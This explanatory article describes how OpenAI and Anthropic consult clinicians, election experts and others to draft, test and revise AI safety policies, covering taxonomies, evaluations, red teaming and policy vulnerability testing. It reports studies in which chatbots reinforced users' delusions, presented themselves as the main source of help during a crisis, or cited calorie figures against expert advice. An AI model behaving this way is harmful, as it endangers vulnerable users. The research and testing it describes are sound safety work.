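# How AI developers use outside experts to test and defend their safety policies

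## What is a safety policy position, and why do developers consult outsiders about it?

A safety policy position is an AI developer's stated rule or claim about acceptable use, model behaviour, tolerable risk, required safeguards or desirable law. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each publish documents on what customers may do with their models, how the models should respond, and which dangers would oblige the company to add protections. Engineers seldom know enough to write these positions alone. A rule on self-harm draws on psychiatry, a rule on pathogens draws on virology, and a rule on teenagers raises questions that no single profession can answer. Developers therefore consult outsiders, including clinicians, security specialists, academics, advocacy groups and occasionally members of the public.

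### The kinds of position

A usage policy sets rules that customers must follow. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids them to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm", and counts a request for methods as a breach. Other clauses set conditions. For example, a business that uses Claude to recommend a treatment to a particular patient must first have the recommendation reviewed by a qualified person with authority to change it, and must tell the patient that AI was involved. The current text takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

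A behaviour specification describes how the model itself should act, and the company trains the model towards that description. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The first, according to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), is to put teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". Such a rule states an intention, and the model may fall short of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

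In a safety framework, a developer makes promises about its own conduct. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on its Transparency Hub, where it reports on its voluntary commitments. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue ends their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains such as AI development. Anthropic promises to add security and deployment safeguards once a model reaches a threshold.

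Some positions take the form of a feature. Before elections in certain countries, Anthropic shows a banner on Claude.ai that directs people with voting questions to an authoritative source. In the United States, it worked with the organisation Democracy Works on this. Other positions concern what governments should do. For example, Anthropic endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to authorise a national programme that gives American researchers access to computing power, data and models.

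The help an outsider can give depends on the kind of position. A lawyer can check a usage clause for loopholes just by reading it. Finding out whether a model follows a behaviour rule requires testing the model, and a threshold on biological weapons needs review by someone who knows which steps in making such a weapon are hard.

### What outsiders can supply

The simplest reason for a developer to consult outsiders is that they know facts it doesn't. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, told Anthropic which signals often appear when an adult grooms a child. Anthropic reports that it used this information to update its classifiers (programs that scan conversations for violations), strengthen its usage policy, fine-tune its models and test later models.

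Outsiders can also raise objections that the drafters missed, including ones they could have worked out for themselves. For example, a suicide-prevention worker who reads a ban on discussing suicide methods may point out that counsellors and bereaved relatives have reasons to ask about them.

The third thing is legitimacy, which means that members of the public have reason to accept that the company reached its rule properly, even if they would have chosen a different one. Developers have a direct interest in this. One of OpenAI's three goals for its Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The other two are usefulness and the prevention of serious harm, and OpenAI acknowledges that the goals can conflict.

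Consulting outside experts can improve a policy without giving the public much more reason to trust it. OpenAI showed an early draft of its teen principles to the American Psychological Association and says it received important insights. The announcement quotes the association's chief executive, who encourages developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users" and wants trusted adults to supervise young people's use. He does not mention OpenAI's principles or endorse putting teen safety above every other goal. OpenAI did not name any change it made because of the review. The draft may well have improved, but a sceptical parent has little more reason than before to trust the result.

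Guidance for AI developers usually lists more benefits of consultation than these three. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none issued by private companies, and found five expected benefits. A better grasp of the setting in which people will use a system (26 organisations) and better anticipation of risks (22) correspond roughly to facts and objections. Public understanding and trust (16) and public scrutiny (15) belong with legitimacy. The fifth, also named by 26 organisations, is a shift of decision power towards the people a system affects. Outsiders would gain this power from the company, and a developer that wants only information has no need to grant it.

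The same researchers surveyed 130 AI practitioners about their reasons for involving others in a specific project. The most common reason, chosen by 58 percent, was understanding stakeholders' needs. Only 14 percent chose public trust, and 11 percent chose giving agency to the people affected. One interviewee said that domain experts were there "to give us their professional OK", because the team did not want to break the law. These figures provide little direct evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because most respondents came from a paid research panel and worked across many industries. A company whose chatbot is often in the news also has stronger reasons to care about public trust than the maker of a warehouse scheduling tool. Still, the survey suggests that a company's motive for consulting is often narrower than the reasons other people give for it.

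### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a reply raises the risk that the user will attempt suicide is a question of fact. It may be very hard to answer, since no one can run a trial on a single reply, but clinicians know the research and have seen cases, so their judgement should count for more than an engineer's. How much risk to minors is acceptable for the sake of adults' freedom is also a question of values. A psychiatrist can say a good deal about the risk, but her training gives her no special authority on how to weigh it against that freedom.

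OpenAI's age prediction shows how one product decision can involve both. The company uses information from an account to estimate whether its owner is under 18. When it is not confident, it defaults to the under-18 experience, so some adults will get a restricted service until they verify their age.

A simple calculation (an illustration, not OpenAI's own method) separates the parts. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, *H* the harm of giving a minor the adult version, and *C* the cost of giving an adult the restricted one. Restricting the account does less expected harm than leaving it open when

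*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the company should restrict only accounts that are more likely than not to belong to minors. If exposing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the cut-off drops to a 10 percent chance that the account belongs to a minor. Engineers can estimate *p*, psychologists can describe what *H* consists of and how often it occurs, and adults can report how the restrictions affect them, but no study can establish how much worse one error is than the other. Whoever sets the cut-off weighs teenagers' safety against adults' liberty, knowingly or not, and defaulting to the restricted version implies a heavy weight on teenagers' safety.

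Anthropic instead bars under-18s from Claude.ai. When it detects signs of a younger user, it disables the account and offers an age check through an outside firm, Yoti. It still lets other companies build products for minors on its models if they follow additional guidelines. Both developers can read the same research on adolescents, so their rules must differ at least partly because of their products and customers or how they weigh the interests at stake.

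Experts can still help with questions of value. They can explain what a choice would lead to, notice that a company has treated two similar cases differently, and report what their own profession has settled on after long argument. The problem arises when a value judgement is given the authority of a factual one. The psychologists' statement published by OpenAI contains both kinds of judgement. It includes the scientific claim that human interaction is critical to a child's development. It also includes the judgement that adults should supervise young people's use of AI "thoroughly", which depends partly on how much privacy one thinks a sixteen-year-old should have. A parent or a sixteen-year-old has as much standing as a psychologist on that question.

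### How much say outsiders get

The usual scale for degrees of involvement comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and had watched officials use the word "participation" for almost anything. Her 1969 paper, *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted participation into eight rungs according to how much power the participants had over the outcome.

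| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat people on rubber-stamp committees to engineer their support | Nonparticipation |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the participants as the problem to cure | Nonparticipation |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, from officials to citizens | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions, with no assurance of acting on them | Tokenism |
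| 5. Placation | Citizens advise; powerholders keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate ground rules that neither can change alone | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold a majority of seats or a veto | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens govern the programme themselves | Citizen power |

Two of her cases sit on the consultation rung and turned out very differently. In New Haven, officials met 300 residents to discuss a grant proposal that the residents had no part in drafting. The residents were angry, so the officials called for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. The vote won the officials no trust, and the residents went on to demand control of the programme, eventually winning eleven of the twenty-one seats on its board. In Denver, planners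 had assumed that people whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed lessons in consumer education. Consultation corrected this assumption, because residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the lessons and set up credit institutions.

Arnstein expected big business to face similar demands next. On her scale, a company that publishes its usage policy is informing, and one that shows a draft to a professional body is consulting. A standing advisory council that the company may overrule counts as placation. Examples of the higher rungs are scarce among AI developers. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect members of the company's board and, over time, appoint a majority of it. This gives the trustees real power over who directs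 the company, but they are chosen for their expertise and do not represent the people whom a given rule affects.

Arnstein acknowledged several of the ladder's limits herself. She called it a simplification, thought the real world might have 150 rungs, and warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The ladder also fits less well when the people consulted are specialists. Arnstein wrote about poor residents whose own neighbourhoods were at stake. A toxicologist advising on a chemical weapons threshold doesn't have that kind of stake, and what she knows about nerve agents is true whether or not she has a vote. On factual questions, the company only needs to listen to experts and understand them. Power matters more for legitimacy and for questions of value, where the people burdened by a rule can reasonably ask for some power over the decision.

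### When advice arrives

What outside advice can change depends on when the company asks for it. The earliest point is when the company decides which dangers need a rule at all. Anthropic works with outside experts at this stage to develop threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how. Outsiders consulted later can only answer the questions the company has already chosen. Arnstein describes repeated surveys in which poor mothers ranked small playgrounds as their top wish. Most did not know what else they could ask for, and she suspected that they might have answered differently had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible.

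The next stage is drafting, which includes the psychologists' review of OpenAI's teen principles. In testing, outsiders try the rule or the model and report where it fails. In policy vulnerability testing, for example, Anthropic and outside specialists test topics from the company's usage policy. After testing comes the launch decision. Outsiders can present findings to the people who decide, but the company normally makes the decision itself. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that includes its decision on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. Independent parties may review the report, but Anthropic doesn't mention a veto for them.

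Review continues after launch because some faults appear only in use. Anthropic takes reports from users and pays outside researchers who find security flaws. Some revisions only clarify a rule. In August 2025, the company rewrote its clause on law enforcement without changing what it allowed. It explained in its *Usage policy update* that the old exceptions sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted.

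In ordinary commercial practice, most outside advice comes late in development. The most common methods in the survey by Kallina and colleagues were prototype testing (42 percent) and usability testing (41 percent), both of which need something already built. Eight of their ten interviewees said that work with outsiders was concentrated in the later stages, and none described setting a system's objectives with the people who would use it or be affected by it. By then, outsiders can get details such as a screen or a sentence changed, but rarely the system's purpose.

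When a developer says it consulted experts, it can mean very different things. Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments lists nine techniques for assessing risk, with separate entries for threat modelling, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), expert consultations, external evaluations and policy vulnerability testing. In an expert consultation, specialists comment on how the company identifies risks, which they can do without using the model. In an external evaluation, a body such as the UK AI Security Institute or the research organisation METR tests the model. Anthropic says it "may employ" these techniques, so the list doesn't show that any particular model went through all nine.

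## How does expert knowledge become a written rule for a model?

To get clinical knowledge into a chatbot, people have to describe the situations that matter, decide what a good reply looks like in each, write this down, train the model on it and check the result. OpenAI described how it did this in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The announcement concerns a 3 October update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. The update dealt with three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania, those about suicide and self-harm, and those in which a user seems to depend emotionally on the chatbot.

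As part of this update, OpenAI wrote a rule into the Model Spec that the model should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) lists four parts of an appropriate response to psychosis: recognising it, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and providing resources. The rule covers only the second of these and leaves most of the clinical questions open.

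OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply takes the fear seriously, then says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It offers a calming exercise, suggests talking to a professional, a doctor or a trusted person, and gives the US crisis number. A clinician could still question it because the crisis number comes late and the reply ends by inviting the user to keep talking to ChatGPT. A written rule has to settle details such as whether that invitation is good care or a mistake.

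### The five steps

OpenAI first defines the problem by mapping types of potential harm. It then writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the properties of sensitive conversations and of ideal and undesired replies. The mental health taxonomy covers emergencies such as psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as an isolated delusion. The emotional reliance taxonomy distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This distinction determines which users the model will try to steer towards other people.

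The announcement describes the taxonomies without reproducing them, but a published clinical codebook suggests what they might look like. The codebook used in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) has five items. A rater marks whether a reply names the specific danger, shows empathy, encourages the user to seek support, gives a specific resource such as a hotline, and invites further discussion. Each item turns a professional norm into a feature that a rater can mark as present or absent. Some norms are harder to mark consistently than others, since it is harder to judge whether a reply has recognised a risk than to spot a phone number. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, clinicians' agreement ranged from 0.64 for naming the danger to 0.82 for giving a specific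 resource.

The second step is to measure how often the problem occurs, using tests, user research and data from real conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap.

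These estimates are fragile because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI puts the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01 percent, or 100 in a million. Suppose that a detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of all other messages (an illustration, not OpenAI's own error rates). The share of its flags that are correct is

0.99 × 100 / (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900) ≈ 0.01.

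The detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms while finding 99 real cases. A slight change to the detector or to the definition of a delusion could therefore change the estimate a lot, and OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially.

Outside experts formally join at the third step, validation, when OpenAI reviews its definitions and policies with mental health and safety specialists. The experts respond to what the company has drafted, which is consultation in Arnstein's sense. OpenAI reports that the clinicians validated its areas of focus. It had started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its existing work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. A psychiatrist who would have started elsewhere, say with eating disorders, could object at this stage, after OpenAI had already made its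 plan.

In the fourth step, mitigation, OpenAI trains the model towards the desired replies and changes the product. For example, it widened access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models. In the fifth step, it measures again and revises.

### What the clinicians did

OpenAI recruits clinicians through its Global Physician Network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from the network contributed to the October work. According to OpenAI, each did at least one of these tasks: writing ideal replies to mental health prompts, clinically analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or giving general advice on the approach.

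These jobs draw on different parts of a clinician's knowledge. Writing an ideal reply helps when the knowledge is hard to state as a rule. A psychiatrist, for example, may find it easier to show how she would answer a frightened patient than to explain it. Analyzing a bad reply can reveal a distinction that the taxonomy lacks. Rating replies requires less invention because the text already exists. General advice could in principle change the definitions. OpenAI doesn't say how many people did each job, so readers can infer little from the figure of 170 about how many contributed to the rules.

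### What the results measure

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model replies to serious mental health situations and compared the updated GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and estimated how the model's replies had changed in real use.

| Type of conversation | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated compliance score, previous GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use |
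|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related signs | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (n = 507) | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most informative of the three, because people with relevant training made the judgements. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of replies. The reductions are relative, though, and OpenAI does not give the underlying rates. A 39 percent reduction could mean a fall from 60 undesired replies in a hundred to about 37, or from 10 to about 6.

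The automated scores look far better than the clinicians' ratings. On the mental health test, non-compliant replies fell from 73 percent to 8 percent. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o and the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. Still, the 92 percent compliance rate alone gives a rosier picture than the clinicians' ratings support.

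OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a related set of automated tests in which language models check whether each reply contains anything that OpenAI's policy disallows. On these tests the mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 and the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI built both sets around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. Choosing such cases makes the tests useful to engineers, who learn little from cases that every model handles well, but it means that the error rates do not describe ordinary use. It also exaggerates the improvement. If a company collects the questions that one model got wrong, a second model will usually do better on them even if it is no better overall, because it makes different mistakes. This effect could hardly explain the whole rise in the mental health score, but it probably explains some of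 it.

A more basic limit is that OpenAI uses its own taxonomies both to train the model and to measure its performance. A high score therefore shows that the model learned the rule, but doesn't show whether the rule is right. If a taxonomy wrongly treated some reply as ideal, training would make that reply more common and the score would rise. OpenAI also reported no figures on outcomes for users, such as whether they slept better, sought treatment or harmed themselves less often.

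### From single messages to a remembered history

OpenAI kept measuring after October, and with GPT-5.1 it made the tests for mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard safety review before release. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), it announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. By then, a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

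OpenAI next changed what ChatGPT remembers. A request for the lethal dose of a drug may look like homework if the model cannot see that the same user spoke of wanting to die the day before. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that are relevant to a serious safety concern. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to such a concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time.

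Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network advised on when the system should create a summary, how much earlier context may be relevant, and how long the model should take it into account. Clinical knowledge bears directly on these questions. A forensic psychologist, for example, has some idea of how long a threat stays worrying. The decision also depends on how much weight to give the user's privacy, which is a question of value. A longer memory may catch more danger, but it also means the model takes a remark made on a bad night into account for longer.

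In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases involving harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39 and 52 percent respectively. OpenAI again omits the starting rates. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect ChatGPT's replies in a later conversation without the user knowing why. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

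Expert advice can also shape a procedure that people carry out. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name someone OpenAI may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. An automated system flags the conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and a small trained team reviews the case. The contact then receives a brief notice that includes none of the chat. OpenAI developed the feature with its physician network, its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and the American Psychological Association.

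### Independent clinical tests

Outside researchers have tested the same kinds of behaviour by their own standards. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms and 79 ordinary ones. Clinicians rated how appropriate each reply was without knowing which version had produced it. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that a psychotic message had about 43 times the odds of a worse rating than an ordinary one on the free version, and about nine times on GPT-5 Auto, the paid default. The researchers ran the test on 28 and 29 August 2025, five weeks before OpenAI's update, so it confirms that OpenAI had a problem to fix but cannot show whether the fix worked. When *JAMA Psychiatry* published the study in March 2026, Psychiatric News Alert reported the researchers' caveat that newer versions had appeared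 since the test.

In a later test, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one per simulated day, in November and December 2025. The messages portray an isolated, sleepless user who slides from odd experiences into psychosis, with delusions that come to include the AI itself. Four psychology students rated every reply against criteria from a clinical psychologist. GPT-4o first treated the user's state as a clinical matter on day 22, GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14 and GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7. These results are consistent with OpenAI's claim of progress since GPT-4o.

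Neither GPT-5.1 model advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Both offered support and referred to themselves as a source of help, even after they had clearly identified a crisis. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised stepping away on 28 of the 30 days, starting on day 3, and Sterna and colleagues criticise it for medicalising the conversation too early. Claude Opus 4.5 combined warm support with advice to step away on 23 days. Small differences between the models mean little, because each model had only one conversation and raters agreed poorly on the support scale. The researchers also had to recode the advice to step away under a stricter definition, after which two coders agreed on 95 percent of a sample.

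ChatGPT's break reminders, a product feature, might supply some of what the replies lacked. But OpenAI's own sample reply to the user who feared aircraft also ends by encouraging more conversation. If this is good practice under OpenAI's taxonomy, it will never count as a fault in a compliance test.

Judd and colleagues found the opposite fault when they tested how another model responds to suicide risk. They asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients who revealed one risk factor for suicide after another, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt. The therapists collected and marked 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite further discussion. Judd and colleagues regard this as a hazard, because a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel dismissed.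 Together with the psychosis test, their result shows why a taxonomy needs separate cases, since encouraging someone to continue may be right when they are suicidal but harmful when they believe that the chatbot is sending them secret messages.

Other results are mixed on whether newer models are safer. *Between Help and Harm*, which tested how five models handle crises, found that the small model gpt-5-nano was significantly safer than gpt-4o-mini. 404 Media reported on a study that used delusional conversations of 116 turns, in which GPT-4o was among the riskiest models and GPT-5.2 did better. But *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which compared general-purpose models with Ash, a mental health AI, found harmful replies to self-harm and suicide prompts from GPT-5 in 12 percent of cases, GPT-5.1 in 44 percent and GPT-5.2 in 29 percent. Those percentages depend on that study's own prompts and definition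 of harm, but they suggest that a new model can do worse than an earlier one by some clinical standards.

There is still little evidence about real patients. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the health records of a large American medical system and found that interactions with AI that worsened psychosis were most common among patients in their first episode. Many cases occurred after the release of GPT-4o, but the study's design cannot establish that the model caused them.

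### Anthropic and ThroughLine

Anthropic has described similar work in less detail. Its partner on self-harm and mental health is ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic says that the two worked out where and how models should respond in these situations, and that it passed the insights to the team that trains Claude. The aim was for Claude to respond with more nuance, without refusing to engage or misreading what a user intends. A crisis service has different knowledge from a psychiatrist's, such as how people in distress write to a stranger online and which local services can take them on.

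Anthropic also uses a general tool, the Unified Harm Framework, when it drafts policies. Staff use it to consider five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy), along with the likelihood and scale of misuse. For example, if Claude refused to discuss suicide at all, it would avoid the physical risk of giving out methods, but it might cause psychological harm by leaving a grieving parent feeling rejected. The framework helps staff notice both risks but doesn't rank them. Anthropic describes it as a structured lens rather than a formal grading system.

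OpenAI's account is easier to criticise because it contains numbers. Anthropic's post reports no ratings by ThroughLine, no rules changed on its advice and no comparison of Claude before and after the partnership. The partnership may have improved Claude as much as the 170 clinicians improved ChatGPT, but outsiders have less evidence to judge it by.

### PolicyPad: writing a rule and trying it at once

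Clinicians who advise on a rule often cannot see how it affects a model. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in 19 online workshops that OpenAI held with outside researchers between January and April 2024. Nine American mental health experts first sorted example queries into a taxonomy, and later drafted rules and voted on them.

One of their rules is stricter than the professional practice it came from, because the experts trusted the model's judgement less than their own. One expert said that playing down a client's feelings can sometimes help in therapy, but that a model would struggle to tell when, so the group barred the model from doing it at all.

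The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they could not check a rule for side effects. They also spent a lot of time on wording. Their best ideas tended to come from concrete examples. When they read a message about dark thoughts, one wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking users to rate how safe they felt on a scale from zero to ten, and a third proposed asking how much users could afford to pay for therapy.

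Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad in response, refining it with the same experts over three sessions. The group writes its policy in a shared document, and each member has a private chat panel beside it for trying out a model (Llama 3.3 70B) that receives the policy as its instructions. The panel contains sample conversations between a user and a chatbot, called scenarios. An expert can regenerate the latest reply under the new policy, continue the conversation to look for failures, or share a scenario so that everyone can edit the reply together. After such an edit, a second model suggests a rule that would have led to the improved reply. Each time the group saves a version of the policy, the system regenerates the replies in every scenario and checks the policy against a short list of quality criteria, such as clear wording.

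The researchers tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, in eight small groups. Each group wrote one section of a policy with PolicyPad and another with a simpler tool, which had the same editor and model but lacked the built-in scenarios and quality checks. One section dealt with tone and the other with firm limits on behaviour. The researchers varied the order of tools and tasks, and gave the groups 25 minutes to draft each section.

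With PolicyPad, 40 statements (51.9 percent) were novel, compared with 10 (18.2 percent) with the simpler tool. A statement counted as novel if its idea did not appear in OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's constitution or principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. A language model screened each statement three times, and two members of the research team judged those that passed. The two agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.41) and settled most differences by discussion.

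The new statements mainly filled in procedures that general policies leave vague. One mental health group wanted the model to refer users to a therapist once treatment called for a specific technique, such as exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another wanted the model to give crisis information with very little other text. Two legal groups wanted the model to establish basic facts, such as the user's jurisdiction, before helping fully. One of them also said the model may answer "what can I do" questions but should leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer.

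Some professional norms did not carry over to models. Some lawyers pointed out that their ethical rules bind only lawyers, and that a model following those rules could not suggest answers at all. The groups also differed on whether a model should ever act like a therapist.

Novel policies are not necessarily better. Experts who rated the policies of another group in their field gave work from both tools a typical score of 4 out of 5, with no significant difference in agreement or coverage of important considerations. PolicyPad also had some advantage in the comparison, since groups using the simpler tool received only the opening messages of the scenarios, and only on request. Five of the ten mental health experts had been in the original workshops. Participants accepted every rule that the system suggested after an edit, sometimes because an imperfect suggestion gave them further ideas,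 so a language model did part of the drafting.

Feng and colleagues gave the policies to the model as instructions. They did not train a model on them or test them with people seeking help, and they describe the results as rough prototypes that a developer would still have to refine. All but two of the experts worked in the United States, so rules about confidentiality or crisis services might need rewriting for other countries.

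## How do outside experts test whether a usage policy works?

A usage policy can seem sound but fail once people use the model, so developers ask specialists to question the model and compare its replies with the policy. Anthropic calls its version "policy vulnerability testing". OpenAI's external red teaming is broader because outsiders look for harmful or unwanted behaviour whether or not a policy already covers it.

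### Policy vulnerability testing, step by step

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) gives the fullest description of the method. Anthropic and its partners begin by choosing a policy area and the problems to look for. For elections, the problems might include wrong answers about how to vote, unequal treatment of candidates, or attempts to target voters with false claims. Anthropic has also worked with experts in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health.

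The election tests checked whether someone could use the model to break the policy, and whether someone with good intentions might get harmful, outdated or inaccurate information. A company that only checks for violations would miss the second problem, because a voter who asks an honest question hasn't broken any rule.

The experts then turn their concerns into test conversations. They start with questions an ordinary user might ask and move on to deliberate attempts at misuse. They try each prompt several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model gives a bad reply to a prompt 5 percent of the time. A tester would need to try that prompt 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a bad reply.

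Next, the experts record the replies and judge them against the policy. They write down the correct answer to each factual question and the answer they would prefer to each contested one. They also note whether the model refused or added a warning. Sometimes they ask other companies' models the same questions, which can show whether a fault is specific to Claude.

After each round, the experts and Anthropic's staff meet to discuss the findings, identify gaps and decide what to fix first. Anthropic then changes the policy, the model or the systems that detect violations, and runs the tests again.

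### The 2024 elections

Anthropic's partners for its election work included Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The experts asked practical questions, such as which forms of voter ID Ohio accepts and how someone in Cape Town can register to vote. They found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave incorrect or outdated answers about registration and voting requirements. The model had no internet access, so its answers could not reflect rules that had changed since its training.

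Anthropic and its partners identified about ten remedies. The most visible was the election banner on Claude.ai, which appeared when a detection system flagged a user's question as possibly time-sensitive. It linked Americans to TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works, and Europeans to the European Parliament's voting instructions.

The banner was a suitable response because training data that ends in August 2023 cannot include a deadline that officials set in 2024. But the banner helps only if the detector recognises the question and the user follows the link. People who use Claude through another company's product never see it.

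Anthropic also added the date at which Claude's knowledge ends to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In training, it rewarded the model for referring people to authoritative sources. Other remedies included having Claude give longer answers to sensitive questions and withhold personal opinions on controversial political topics. Anthropic clarified the usage policy's bans on generating misinformation, interfering with elections and advocating for parties or candidates. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* explains that the company also had its own election tests, so outside experts may not have prompted every change.

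Experts can only write and judge so many questions by hand, so Anthropic gave some of their questions to a language model as examples and had it generate hundreds more. One set contained over 700 questions about European Union elections. Staff checked a random sample of 64 and found that 89 percent were relevant extensions of the experts' work. Anthropic argues that the large number of questions makes up for the noise from the rest. That is true if the noise is random, but if the irrelevant questions are unusually easy, adding more of them makes the model look better than it is.

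The retests showed a 47.2 percent improvement in how often Claude mentioned its knowledge cutoff where appropriate, and a 10.4 percent improvement in how often it referred people to reliable sources. The second compares Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, which differed in much more than this one reward, so it can't isolate the effect of the new training. The first comparison is better because Anthropic also tested Claude 3 Opus without its system prompt. Neither figure measures whether voters ended up with the right information.

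In 2024, Anthropic conducted more than a dozen rounds of policy vulnerability testing. It completed tests before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union.

### Three causes of a bad reply

Suppose a resident asks Claude where to vote, and Claude names the town library, which stopped being a polling station last spring. People need to know what caused the error before they can fix it.

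The policy may not cover the case. If it bans deliberate misinformation but doesn't address honest answers that have gone out of date, the reply broke no rule, and someone has to write one. The new rule might require the model to state when its knowledge ends and refer the resident to the election office. That rule could also be wrong. If it required the model to refer every election question to that office, a pupil who asked who won in 1948 would get a referral instead of an answer. Someone would then have to narrow the rule, because training the model to follow it more strictly would make the problem worse.

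Or the rule may be fine, but the model doesn't follow it. The model names the library without giving a date or a referral, although the rule clearly asks for both. Rewriting the rule would achieve little, so the developer needs to train the model further or change its system prompt.

Finally, enforcement may miss the problem. Suppose a classifier is meant to detect questions about voting and trigger a banner. The resident writes, "Is it still the library on Tuesday?", and the classifier does not detect it. The company then has to train the classifier on indirect wording like this.

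Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, describes a real case in which the model departed from professional advice. Eating disorder experts recommend not drawing attention to numbers, but Opus 5 gave calorie totals and body mass index more often than earlier models did, to try to convince users that their eating habits were dangerous. Anthropic changed the system prompt on Claude.ai and reports that this improved the replies. Helpline information was also outdated, like the voting information, so the prompt directs people to a working helpline instead of one that has closed.

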